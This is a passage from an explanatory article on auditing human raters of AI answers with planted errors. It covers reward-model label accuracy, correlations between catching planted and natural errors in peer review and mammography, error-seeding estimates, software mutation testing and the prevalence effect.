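In a reward model trained on these labels, the sound answer's lead in score, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, would be as follows for the four cases in the first table:

| Catch rate | Equally well written | Flawed answer better written |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 1.82 | 1.59 |

When the flawed answer is better written ($a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.35$), raising the catch rate from 33% to 80% increases the sound answer's lead about eightfold. The lead disappears when raters catch 25% of the errors, and below that the reward model learns to score the flawed answer higher. At 9%, the rate at which single nurses caught the wrong dose, only 40% of labels would favour the sound answer.

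The developer may not notice, because it usually tests a reward model on more labels from the same raters. If 55% of those labels favour the sound answer, a reward model that always preferred it would agree with only 55% of the labels and look hardly better than guessing.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that experts agreed on 71.4% of 5,651 pairs of answers, and treats this as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their labels. It attributes most of its model's remaining disagreement with the labels to ambiguous pairs. Some of those pairs may be ambiguous, but experts also disagree when one catches an error that another misses.

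Instead of collecting preference labels, some developers have experts write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question, and an AI model uses it to score answers. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in medical answers and used rubrics to score each answer with and without the error. On HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by physicians, the most common result was a tie. Counting each tie as half a win, the original answer won 60% of the time. Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in training, so a tie means that a model gets the same reward with or without the error.

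The grader can only penalise an error that a criterion covers, and physicians can't list in advance every wrong dose an answer might contain. Dose errors were among those the rubrics detected least often. But clinicians reviewed a sample of nine, with two people judging each, and all of them said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

Farrow and colleagues then had an AI system check each claim in 380 of the tied pairs against web searches. It flagged about 78% of the planted errors that had not changed the rubric scores, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody verified those claims, so some may have been natural errors.

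## Do raters who catch planted errors also catch natural ones?

A developer could give 200 doctors the same planted errors and keep the doctors who caught the most. This only makes sense if those doctors also catch more of the natural errors. Studies of peer reviewers and radiologists suggest people who catch more planted errors usually do catch more natural ones, but the link is often weak.

Researchers measure such a link with a correlation, $r$, which is 1 when two scores rise together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. A more concrete way to read it is to pick two raters at random and ask how often the one with the better test score also does better in ordinary work. If both scores follow bell curves, the answer (with the arcsine in radians) is

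$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This is 50% for a correlation of 0, 57% for 0.23 and 68% for 0.53.

### Peer reviewers and their editors' ratings

Callaham and colleagues (1998) followed the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal for three and a half years. Editors rated 4,161 reviews by 395 reviewers on a scale of 1 to 5, and 124 of those reviewers also reviewed the journal's invented paper on a migraine drug. A reviewer's average rating from editors correlated at 0.53 with the number of flaws they reported in the invented paper. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones.

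A correlation of 0.53 means that the two measures share about 28% of their variance ($0.53^2 \approx 0.28$), but the ratings are of limited use for judging an individual reviewer. If the journal had used them to predict how many flaws each reviewer would report, its typical error would have been only 15% smaller than if it had predicted the average for everyone, because $\sqrt{1 - 0.28} \approx 0.85$.

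An editor's rating is also only a stand-in for the number of natural errors a reviewer catches. The journal's editors combine six aspects of a review into one score, where 3 means satisfactory and 5 means hard to improve (Callaham and Tercier, 2007, *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*). An editor can see which errors a reviewer reported, but not which ones the reviewer missed, unless somebody else noticed them. A clear and well-organised review could therefore earn a 4 while overlooking a fatal flaw. The correlation between planted and natural errors caught could be higher or lower than 0.53.

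The journal also had statistics on how often each reviewer's recommendation matched the editor's decision and how often the reviewer recommended acceptance. Callaham and colleagues found that both were poor guides to the editors' ratings and to the ability to catch planted flaws. A developer who ranks doctors by how often they agree with the majority may have the same problem.

### Radiologists and cancers with a known outcome

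Breast screening allows a more direct comparison because many missed cancers are eventually found. Readers, most of them radiologists, examine mammograms (breast X-rays) of women without symptoms and decide whom to recall for further tests. Examiners assess readers with a *test set* of old mammograms from women whose outcomes are known.

The cancers in a test set are like planted errors in that the examiner knows where they are. But they are real, so their realism is not in doubt. The examiner still chooses which cancers to include, and that choice can make the test easier or harder than ordinary work.

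In England, two readers examine every mammogram. Chen, James and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography*, measured how often each of 536 readers missed a cancer that the second reader then found. They compared this with the number of cancers the same reader missed in the national test scheme, PERFORMS, over three years. The correlation was 0.23, so the two measures share about 5% of their variance.

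Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the test accurately reflects real-life performance is too strong. With 536 readers, the correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it isn't necessarily large. Their count also leaves out cancers that both readers missed, which were probably the hardest to see.

Chen's team had reported similar results at two British Society of Breast Radiology conferences. In the 2018 abstract, they compared 533 readers' test results with the share of women they recalled in the clinic who turned out to have cancer. Kendall's tau was 0.141, which means that in a pair of readers, the one who did better on the test also did better in the clinic about 57% of the time, though the team called the link strong. In the 2019 abstract, 447 readers' test scores for telling cancers from normal mammograms correlated at 0.19 with their real cancer detection rates. Many of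 the same readers were probably in all three analyses, so the results should count as roughly one study.

Results from smaller studies vary more. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) summarises three of them and adds a study of 83 American radiologists. In the table, *sensitivity* is the share of cancers a reader catches, and *specificity* is the share of healthy women the reader doesn't recall for more tests.

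| Study | Readers | Correlation between test and clinical results |
|---|---|---|
| Rutter and Taplin (2000) | 27 | 0.41 for specificity, no clear link for sensitivity |
| Scott and colleagues (2009) | 39 | 0.29 to 0.41, depending on the measure |
| Soh and colleagues (2015) | 20 | 0.30 to 0.57 for several measures, none for test specificity |
| Miglioretti and colleagues, sets with 15 cancers that were harder to see | 83 in the whole study | 0.46 for sensitivity |
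| Miglioretti and colleagues, sets with 30 cancers | as above | −0.28 for sensitivity, which could be chance |
| Chen and colleagues | 536 | 0.23 for missed cancers |

### Why the correlations differ

Small samples probably explain much of the disagreement. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of 27 readers could easily report anything from −0.1 to 0.6.

Each reader also sees few cancers. In the study by Miglioretti and colleagues, the radiologists whose sensitivity could be estimated had read an average of 26 mammograms from women with cancer in three years, and some had read only 10. They caught 87% of the cancers on average. For a radiologist whose true catch rate is 87%, the standard deviation due to chance over 26 cancers is

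$$\sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{26}} \approx 0.066$$

or 6.6 percentage points. This radiologist's record could easily show 80% or 94%, and no test can predict which.

But the most surprising result in the table is that tests with 30 cancers predicted clinical results worse than tests with 15. A shortage of cancers can't explain this, because a test with more cancers measures a reader's catch rate more precisely. The radiologists knew that the sets contained extra cancers, though not how many. In the larger sets, more than a quarter of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. Finding so many cancers may have changed how the radiologists read.

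This explanation is plausible but rests on little data. Miglioretti and colleagues compared several groupings of test sets, and the highest correlation was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.69), based on 36 results. If the finding holds up, it is a reason to hide a few difficult planted errors among many ordinary answers when ranking raters.

### The "laboratory effect"

Readers may also behave differently in a test because no patient depends on the answer. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others new to them. The radiologists performed better and differed less from one another in the clinic than in the laboratory.

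If every reader's score dropped by the same amount, their ranking wouldn't change. The wider spread is more of a problem because it suggests that the test itself caused some of the differences between readers. A developer who dismissed the lowest scorers might lose some doctors who do badly only on tests.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that the radiologists in that experiment had computer assistance in the clinic but not in the laboratory. In their own experiment, they tried to keep conditions the same in both settings. Ten Australian readers each reread 200 mammograms from their own past work, and this time tended to do better in the test than in the clinic.

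The choice of mammograms may explain that improvement. The researchers wanted each set to contain ten cancers that the reader had caught and ten that the reader had missed. Five of the ten sets had fewer than ten missed cancers, but in the other five this design fixed the original catch rate at about 50%. Experienced readers normally catch more than half of the cancers they see, so they would probably have scored higher on a second reading wherever it took place.

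Soh and colleagues also measured how closely the test decisions matched the original ones in the clinic. On their scale, two unrelated readings would score about 0.5. Agreement was between 0.69 and 0.73, and it was lowest when readers couldn't see the woman's earlier mammograms. When five other readers read one set twice under identical conditions, agreement was 0.77. Converted to ordinary correlations, these figures are roughly 0.38 to 0.46 between test and clinic and 0.54 between the repeated readings.

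Much of the mismatch between test and clinic was just individual readers judging the same mammogram differently at different times. The experiment shows that readers make fairly similar decisions about the same mammogram in both settings, but not that the best readers in the test were the best in the clinic, because each reader had a different set of mammograms.

Researchers can avoid the laboratory effect by hiding the test in ordinary work. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which researchers added 100 known cases, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a separate session. The researchers could then compare how many cancers readers missed when cancer was rare and when it was common.

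### A willingness to flag can look like skill

A rater's readiness to object may carry over from a test to ordinary work even if skill doesn't. Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, compared the test results of 41 Australian readers with the change in their cancer detection rates from the two years before the test to the two years after. The change correlated at 0.69 with test sensitivity and at −0.53 with test specificity. Readers whose detection rates rose tended to have caught many cancers in the test but also raised many false alarms.

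The correlation with a combined measure of accuracy, which like d′ doesn't depend on how readily a reader flags, was only 0.07. A developer who counted catches and ignored false alarms would have thought the test predicted improvement very well. The reader's threshold for flagging seems to have predicted it instead.

The study measured changes in readers' detection rates, not which readers detected the most cancers. Some of the changes were probably due to chance. The 28 readers who improved started with a lower median rate than the 13 who got worse (53 cancers per 10,000 women compared with 62), and readers who have had an unlucky two years tend to improve whatever they do.

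### Correcting a correlation for unreliable scores

Chance in either score lowers the correlation between them. A score's *reliability* is the share of its variance that comes from lasting differences between raters. The rest is chance, such as which errors the rater happened to meet or how tired the rater was. If the chance in one score has nothing to do with the chance in the other, it spreads out both sets of scores without making them rise or fall together. The observed correlation is then

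$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

and rearranging the equation gives the correlation that perfectly reliable scores would have:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

The peer reviewers at the emergency medicine journal make a useful example. Callaham and colleagues found that two ratings of the same reviewer correlated at 0.44, which is the reliability of a single rating. Reviewers had about ten ratings each, and an average of ten is more reliable than one:

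$$\frac{10 \times 0.44}{1 + 9 \times 0.44} \approx 0.89$$

The reliability of the flaw counts has to come from elsewhere. In the first BMJ test paper, the variance in the number of errors that reviewers caught was about twice what chance alone would produce. Slightly more than half of it, about 0.55, therefore reflected real differences between reviewers. Using that figure,

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{0.53}{\sqrt{0.89 \times 0.55}} \approx 0.76$$

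The true link between being a highly rated reviewer and catching planted errors may therefore be fairly strong, but 0.76 is a rough estimate. The migraine paper contained more errors than the BMJ paper, which probably made its counts more reliable and the true correlation lower than 0.76. The correlation could also be higher. Callaham and colleagues also say that reviewers accounted for only 20% of the variance in ratings, which seems to be 0.44 squared. If 0.20 is the right reliability for a single rating, the corrected correlation is about 0.85.

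The correction can't turn editors' ratings into a count of natural errors. It also doesn't improve decisions about individual reviewers, because a journal with one test result per reviewer must still rely on the observed correlation of 0.53. To do better, the journal needs a longer test. Increasing the number of planted errors from nine to 40 similar ones would raise the reliability of the count from 0.55 to about 0.84, and the expected correlation from 0.53 to about 0.66.

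Even if chance accounted for half of the variance in each count of missed cancers, the true correlation for the English mammography readers would be only moderate, at 0.46.

### Choosing raters to retrain

Suppose a developer gives 1,000 raters a test with planted errors and looks more closely at the 100 with the lowest scores. If test scores and ordinary performance follow bell curves, the correlation between them determines how many of those 100 are also among the worst raters in ordinary work.

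| Among the 100 lowest scorers | No correlation | $r = 0.23$ | $r = 0.53$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also among the worst 100 in ordinary work | 10 | 18 | 34 |
| Better than average in ordinary work | 50 | 34 | 14 |

A correlation of 0.53 makes the test quite useful for deciding whom to retrain or watch more closely. The developer would find more than three times as many of the worst raters as by picking people at random, and an unnecessary training session does little harm to a good rater. Dismissing all 100 would be much harder to justify, especially if the correlation were 0.23, when a third of them would be better than average.

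Passing the test is weaker evidence about a rater than failing it. Even with a correlation of 0.53, 66 of the worst 100 raters would not be selected for closer review, so a developer can't use a good score to certify that a particular doctor's labels are sound.

A weak test may still be better than relying on credentials. Callaham and Tercier tried to predict the quality of 2,856 reviews from the training and experience of the 306 people who wrote them. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, their statistical model would have picked the acceptable one about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Academic rank and formal training in judging research did not predict quality. However, the journal had already stopped using reviewers who regularly did poor work, which left smaller differences to predict. Callaham and Tercier recommend that journals routinely rate the reviews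 they receive.

Tests and records of ordinary work can also complement each other. A National Academies workshop summary suggests measuring sensitivity with test sets, because American readers see few cancers, and specificity with clinical records, because they see many healthy women. Another suggestion was to combine several years of records. A developer could similarly use planted errors to measure catch rates and ordinary answers to measure false alarms.

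None of these studies scored the same people on planted and natural errors in AI answers. To do that, a developer could plant errors in some of the answers its doctors rate and have a separate team search a sample of the unaltered answers for natural errors. The team would need to check many answers, because if 2% of them contain a natural error, a doctor who rates 1,000 would see only about 20, fewer than the 26 cancers that the American radiologists saw on average.

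Even a perfect correlation between catch rates for planted and natural errors would only show how the doctors rank. Suppose one doctor catches 80% of planted errors and 40% of natural ones, while a colleague catches 60% and 30%. The test ranks them correctly, but the better doctor still misses 60% of the natural errors.

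## Can the catch rate for planted errors show how many natural errors are missed?

The catch rate for planted errors can show how many natural errors are missed only if the two kinds are equally easy to catch, and they often aren't. If they are, and doctors catch half of the errors planted in a set of AI answers, the developer can double the number of natural errors the doctors reported to estimate the total. Software engineers have reasoned this way since the 1970s.

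### The error-seeding estimate

In 1970 the programmer Gerald Weinberg suggested secretly adding bugs to programs to reduce programmers' overconfidence. He borrowed the idea from a military radar system that did something similar to keep its operators alert. In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM proposed that planted bugs could also show how many natural ones a program contains, according to QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part I*.

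Suppose an auditor plants $S$ errors, and reviewers find $s$ of them along with $n$ natural errors. Let $N$ be the unknown total of natural errors. If the reviewers find the same share of both,

$$\frac{n}{N} = \frac{s}{S} \quad\text{so}\quad N = \frac{nS}{s}$$

The *error-seeding estimate* divides the number of natural errors found by the catch rate for planted ones. If the auditor plants 20 errors and the reviewers find 10 of them, along with 12 natural errors, the estimate is 24 natural errors, 12 of them still unfound. In a practice problem from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones, which gives an estimate of 300 real faults, 81 of them still in the program.

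Estimating missed natural errors from the catch rate for planted ones depends on *equal detectability*, the assumption that reviewers are as likely to catch a natural error as a planted one. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of planted errors and find 12 natural ones. Under this assumption, there were 24 natural errors and the reviewers missed 12. But if they are only half as likely to catch a natural error, they catch 25% of them, so there were 48 and they missed 36.

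The mistake is even larger when reviewers do well, so a high catch rate can give a developer false confidence. If reviewers catch 90% of the planted errors and find 12 natural ones, the estimate is that they missed about one natural error. If they catch natural errors only half as often as planted ones, they missed about 15.

Chance affects the estimate too. Reviewers who catch 10 of 20 planted errors could easily have a true catch rate of 30% or 70%, which would put the total number of natural errors at 40 or 17. The auditor must also check that the 12 natural errors they reported are real, because each false alarm raises the estimate by two.

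### Bugs planted to be hard to find

OpenAI's study of bugs in code written by ChatGPT illustrates unequal detectability. McAleese and colleagues wanted difficult bugs for training and testing CriticGPT, their AI critic, so they asked the contractors who planted the bugs to check that a critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably subtler.

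For comparison, the researchers collected natural bugs from answers that a contractor had already scored poorly and clearly explained the problems with. Human reviewers wrote complete critiques of these answers more often than of answers with planted bugs. The researchers call the two sets "quite different".

If planted bugs are harder to catch than natural ones, error seeding will probably overestimate the number of natural bugs. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of the planted bugs and 60% of the natural ones. If they find 12 natural bugs, there are 20 in total, but the estimate would be 40 (12 divided by 30%).

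CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs, and its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on those than on natural bugs. This was because it had learned not to mention many types of error that were rare in the planted set. Human raters who practise on planted errors could pick up the same habit.

McAleese and colleagues also ran an experiment with natural bugs that nobody had to notice first. They collected pairs of ChatGPT's solutions to hard programming problems and used automated tests to establish which one worked. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the working solution, without running the code. Comments from an early critic did not significantly help them. Critics had caught more planted bugs than the contractors did, but that did not make them useful here. (These were unusually hard cases, since ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a working solution at all.)

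### The known natural errors are the ones somebody caught

The OpenAI study compared planted bugs with natural bugs that a contractor had already caught, which were probably easier to catch than other natural bugs. The comparison therefore doesn't show that planted bugs are harder to catch than natural bugs in general.

Suppose a set of answers contains 100 natural errors, 50 easy to catch and 50 hard. Each reviewer catches 80% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones.

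| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the answers | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by the first reviewer | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Of those, also found by the second reviewer | 32 | 2 | 34 |

A researcher who tests the second reviewer on the errors the first one found will measure a catch rate of 68%, although the true rate is 50%. The second reviewer catches only 32% of the errors the first one missed, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. The corrected radiology reports from Wenzhou have the same bias.

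Comparing two reviewers instead of planting errors doesn't solve the problem. A developer could treat the 50 errors the first reviewer found as planted errors and apply the same formula. The second reviewer catches 34 of those 50 and finds 50 errors in all, so the estimate is $50 \times 50 / 34$, or about 74. This is below the true total of 100 because both reviewers tend to miss the hard errors.

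Second contractors, working unaided, gave poor ratings to 6% of OpenAI's "flawless" answers. The share with serious faults is probably higher. If second contractors catch only a third of the serious faults that the first ones missed, about 18% of these answers had one.

The other result doesn't give a total either. Contractors marked down 24% of the answers in which the critic found a problem, but the total depends on how many answers the critic flagged. If the critic flagged a quarter of the "flawless" answers, the contractors marked down 6% of the full set, no more than the second contractors did unaided.

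McAleese and colleagues suggested training AI models to plant the bugs, hoping they would be closer to a model's own mistakes. Two collections from 2025, FLAWS for scientific papers and Better Call CLAUSE for contracts, used errors written by AI models, but this doesn't guarantee realism. A model asked to insert a mistake starts with the correct text and changes it, whereas a model that makes a mistake by accident may build its whole answer around it.

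### Planted and natural flaws in the same summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an earlier OpenAI study, used the same reviewers and task for planted and natural flaws. The reviewers, who were contractors, read a summary of one aspect of a longer text and listed the flaws they found. An AI model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the rest, either honestly or with a deliberate flaw that they tried to make hard to detect. Some reviewers also saw AI comments on the summary.

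The person who planted each flaw checked whether the reviewers had found it. Reviewers caught 27% of the planted flaws unaided and 45% with the AI's comments.

Reviewers found something wrong with 54% of the AI's own summaries unaided and with 78% when they had AI comments. The 54% is not a catch rate, because nobody knew how many of the summaries were flawed. The increase to 78% suggests that unaided reviewers missed flaws in many of them, but not every criticism was correct. The people who wrote the misleading summaries accepted 73% of the unaided criticisms of their own work and 71% of those made with AI comments.

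The misleading summaries allow a small test of the error-seeding estimate. They contained natural flaws as well as the planted one, and Saunders and colleagues report how many valid and "novel" criticisms reviewers made. If "novel" means that the criticism concerned something other than the planted flaw, reviewers found 0.18 natural flaws per summary unaided and 0.24 with AI comments. Most summaries had one planted flaw, so the estimated number of natural flaws per summary is

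$$\frac{0.18}{0.27} \approx 0.67 \quad\text{unaided, and}\quad \frac{0.24}{0.45} \approx 0.53 \quad\text{with AI comments}$$

The summaries were the same with and without the comments, so the two estimates should agree, and the gap between them is small enough to be due to chance. But if natural flaws were caught half as often as planted ones, both with and without the comments, the estimates would still agree and both would be half the true number.

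### Artificial and real faults in software

Software researchers have compared artificial and real errors on a much larger scale. They use *test suites*, collections of automated tests that run a program and compare its output with the right answer. To measure how good a test suite is, they often create *mutants*, copies of the program with one small change made automatically, such as a plus sign turned into a minus sign. A test suite catches a mutant if at least one test fails.

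Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared the two catch rates using a European Space Agency program with 38 real faults found during testing and use. Across 5,000 randomly assembled test suites, the average suite caught 75% of the planted faults (mutants) and 77% of the real ones. The error-seeding estimate would have been very accurate here, since a suite that caught 75% of the mutants and 29 real faults would have given an estimate of 39 real faults, against the 38 known.

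The result was different for hand-planted faults. In seven other programs, the test suites' catch rate was 6 to 34 percentage points lower for these faults than for mutants. Experienced engineers had tried to make these faults realistic, but the researchers who first used them had discarded about 38% as too easy to catch and 18% as too hard. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the remaining faults were harder to catch than real ones. The comparison is indirect, because only the space agency's program had real faults.

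An auditor of doctors could easily make the same choice and discard planted errors that everyone would notice. This lowers the catch rate. Because some natural errors are just as obvious, the error-seeding estimate then exaggerates how many natural errors the doctors missed.

A larger study found that many real faults don't resemble small automatic changes. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 real faults from five Java programs and generated 230,000 mutants, which are copies of the code with small automatic changes. For each real fault, they took the test that had exposed it and checked whether adding it to the suite caught more mutants. It did for 73% of the faults. For another 10% or so, a better set of automatic changes might have helped. For the remaining 17%, the researchers could think of no suitable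 change, mostly because the programmer had chosen the wrong method for the whole calculation.

One of these faults was in a program that had to check whether either of two whole numbers was zero. It multiplied them and checked whether the product was zero. This works for ordinary numbers, but a computer that stores whole numbers in 32 binary digits records $65{,}536 \times 65{,}536$ as zero because the product is too large to fit. The programmer had not mistyped anything, and the method looks right. An AI answer to a medical question may have a similar fault when every dose is correct for the diagnosis but the diagnosis is wrong. An audit that planted errors only by changing numbers and names would not measure how often doctors catch this kind of fault.

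Just and colleagues also found that test suites that caught more mutants usually caught more real faults. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, replied that larger suites catch more of both simply because they contain more tests. When they compared suites of the same size, the correlations fell from 0.35–0.75 to 0.05–0.20. Differences in effort could have the same effect among raters, since a doctor who spends twice as long on each answer will probably catch more errors of both kinds, planted and natural.

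The mutants were still useful. For at least half of the real faults, some mutant behaved almost exactly like the fault, in that mostly the same tests caught both. But only about 1% of all mutants behaved even moderately like a given fault, so the average over thousands of mutants is a poor guide to any particular fault. Papadakis and colleagues also found that the suites with the highest mutant scores were often better at catching real faults than random suites of the same size. A planted-error audit could likewise help a developer improve a panel of raters without giving a reliable count of the errors the panel misses.

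These studies include only real faults that somebody eventually found, so the selection problem remains. Software tests also work just as well after a thousand sound programs, whereas people may become less careful.

### People miss more errors when errors are rare

Even if the planted errors were perfect copies of natural ones, raters might catch a larger share of errors in an audit than in ordinary work because errors are more common in the audit. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when one in two images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did and 30% when one in 100 did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

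Breast screening is close to the rare end of that range. About three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this effect by hiding 100 mammograms with known diagnoses in a hospital's ordinary work and later having six radiologists read them all in one session. None of the 14 radiologists who read the hidden cases reported recognising one. The additions raised the share of women with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%.

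| | Ordinary work (about 1% with cancer) | Test session (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Criterion | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two. The radiologists were more reluctant to flag a mammogram in ordinary work, and this reluctance is the usual explanation of the prevalence effect. They may also have been worse at telling cancers from normal tissue, but the difference in d′ could be due to chance. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work were found by all six radiologists in the test session.

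The radiologists knew that the test session was an experiment, so the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that this can't easily explain the result, because radiologists should be more careful when they believe a real patient depends on them. The hospital's workflow also prevented the researchers from choosing who read which case, so they compared the whole practice's ordinary readings with test readings by six of its members.

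Becoming more reluctant is a reasonable response to rare errors. Suppose a rater wants to make as few mistakes as possible and considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. The rater should flag an answer only when it is more likely to be flawed than sound. If a share $p$ of answers is flawed, the threshold for suspicion should be

$$k = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With a d′ of 2, this rater would catch 84% of the errors when half the answers are flawed, 46% when a tenth are, and 10% when one in 100 is. The people in the laboratory experiment changed much less. Missing a tenfold overdose is also far worse than querying a correct dose, so a doctor should flag answers more readily than the formula implies.

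The prevalence effect can badly distort an error-seeding estimate. Suppose radiologists find 70 cancers in ordinary work. An auditor who used the 88% catch rate from the test session would estimate that there were 80 cancers, with 10 missed. Using the 70% rate from ordinary work, the auditor would estimate 100 cancers, with 30 missed.

About half of the documents in the Cologne proofreading study and in MEDEC contained errors, a far higher share than in real radiology reports. These audits may therefore overstate how many errors the same people would catch in routine work. It is unclear by how much, because searching an image for a tumour is a different task from reading a text.

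### Planting errors that resemble natural ones

An auditor can collect errors from the model that the raters normally judge instead of inventing them. If the model answers the same question 100 times and twice gives 3,000 mg instead of 300 mg, the auditor has two natural errors of a kind that raters will meet.

The auditor should find these errors by a different method from the one raters use, or the collection will contain mainly the errors that people notice. A dose table, a legal database or an automated test can expose a mistake that looks convincing to a reader. The Princeton researchers who built LePhantomCite similarly checked AI-written case summaries against a legal database.

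An auditor can copy a collected error into a sound answer and keep the original answer for comparison, but this works only for errors that fit in a sentence or two. If the model has misread the patient's symptoms, the mistake will affect the diagnosis, the treatment and the advice about when to seek help. The auditor then has to use the model's whole answer, without a matching error-free version for comparison.

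A realistic error rate requires many answers. To show raters 40 planted errors, an auditor needs 2,000 answers at a rate of 2%, compared with 200 at 20%. At ten minutes per answer, that is 333 hours of work instead of 33. Hiding the errors among answers that the raters would have judged anyway takes much less extra work, because only the 40 altered answers are added. Evans and colleagues suggest using their method for routine quality checks. Their system notified a radiologist that a case was a test only when the radiologist tried to file a final report of an abnormality.

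Separate estimates for different types of error also help. Suppose the 20 planted errors in the first example were of two types, and the reviewers were much better at catching one of them:

| Type of error | Planted | Planted errors caught | Natural errors found | Estimated natural total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible on the page | 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Needs outside knowledge | 10 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
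| Both, without separating them | 20 | 10 | 12 | 24 |

The separate estimates add up to 31 natural errors, so the reviewers missed 19 instead of 12. Nearly all of the missed errors need outside knowledge. But the estimate of 20 errors of that type depends on a single caught planted error, and it would have been 10 if the reviewers had caught one more. If they had found no natural errors of that type, the estimate would have been zero. Reviewers who catch each such error 10% of the time would miss all ten in about a third of audits, so an estimate of zero is weak evidence that there are no such errors.

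A developer can check the error-seeding estimate by having specialists search a random sample of the answers that raters passed, with enough time to look everything up. Suppose raters pass 1,000 answers and the specialists find errors in three of the 100 they check. That suggests about 30 flawed answers among the 1,000, although the true number could easily be 10 or 80. If the error-seeding estimate was only five, natural errors are probably harder to catch than the planted ones, and the developer can adjust later estimates to match. The adjustment will hold only while the errors stay similar, so the developer should repeat the search whenever the raters start judging a new model.
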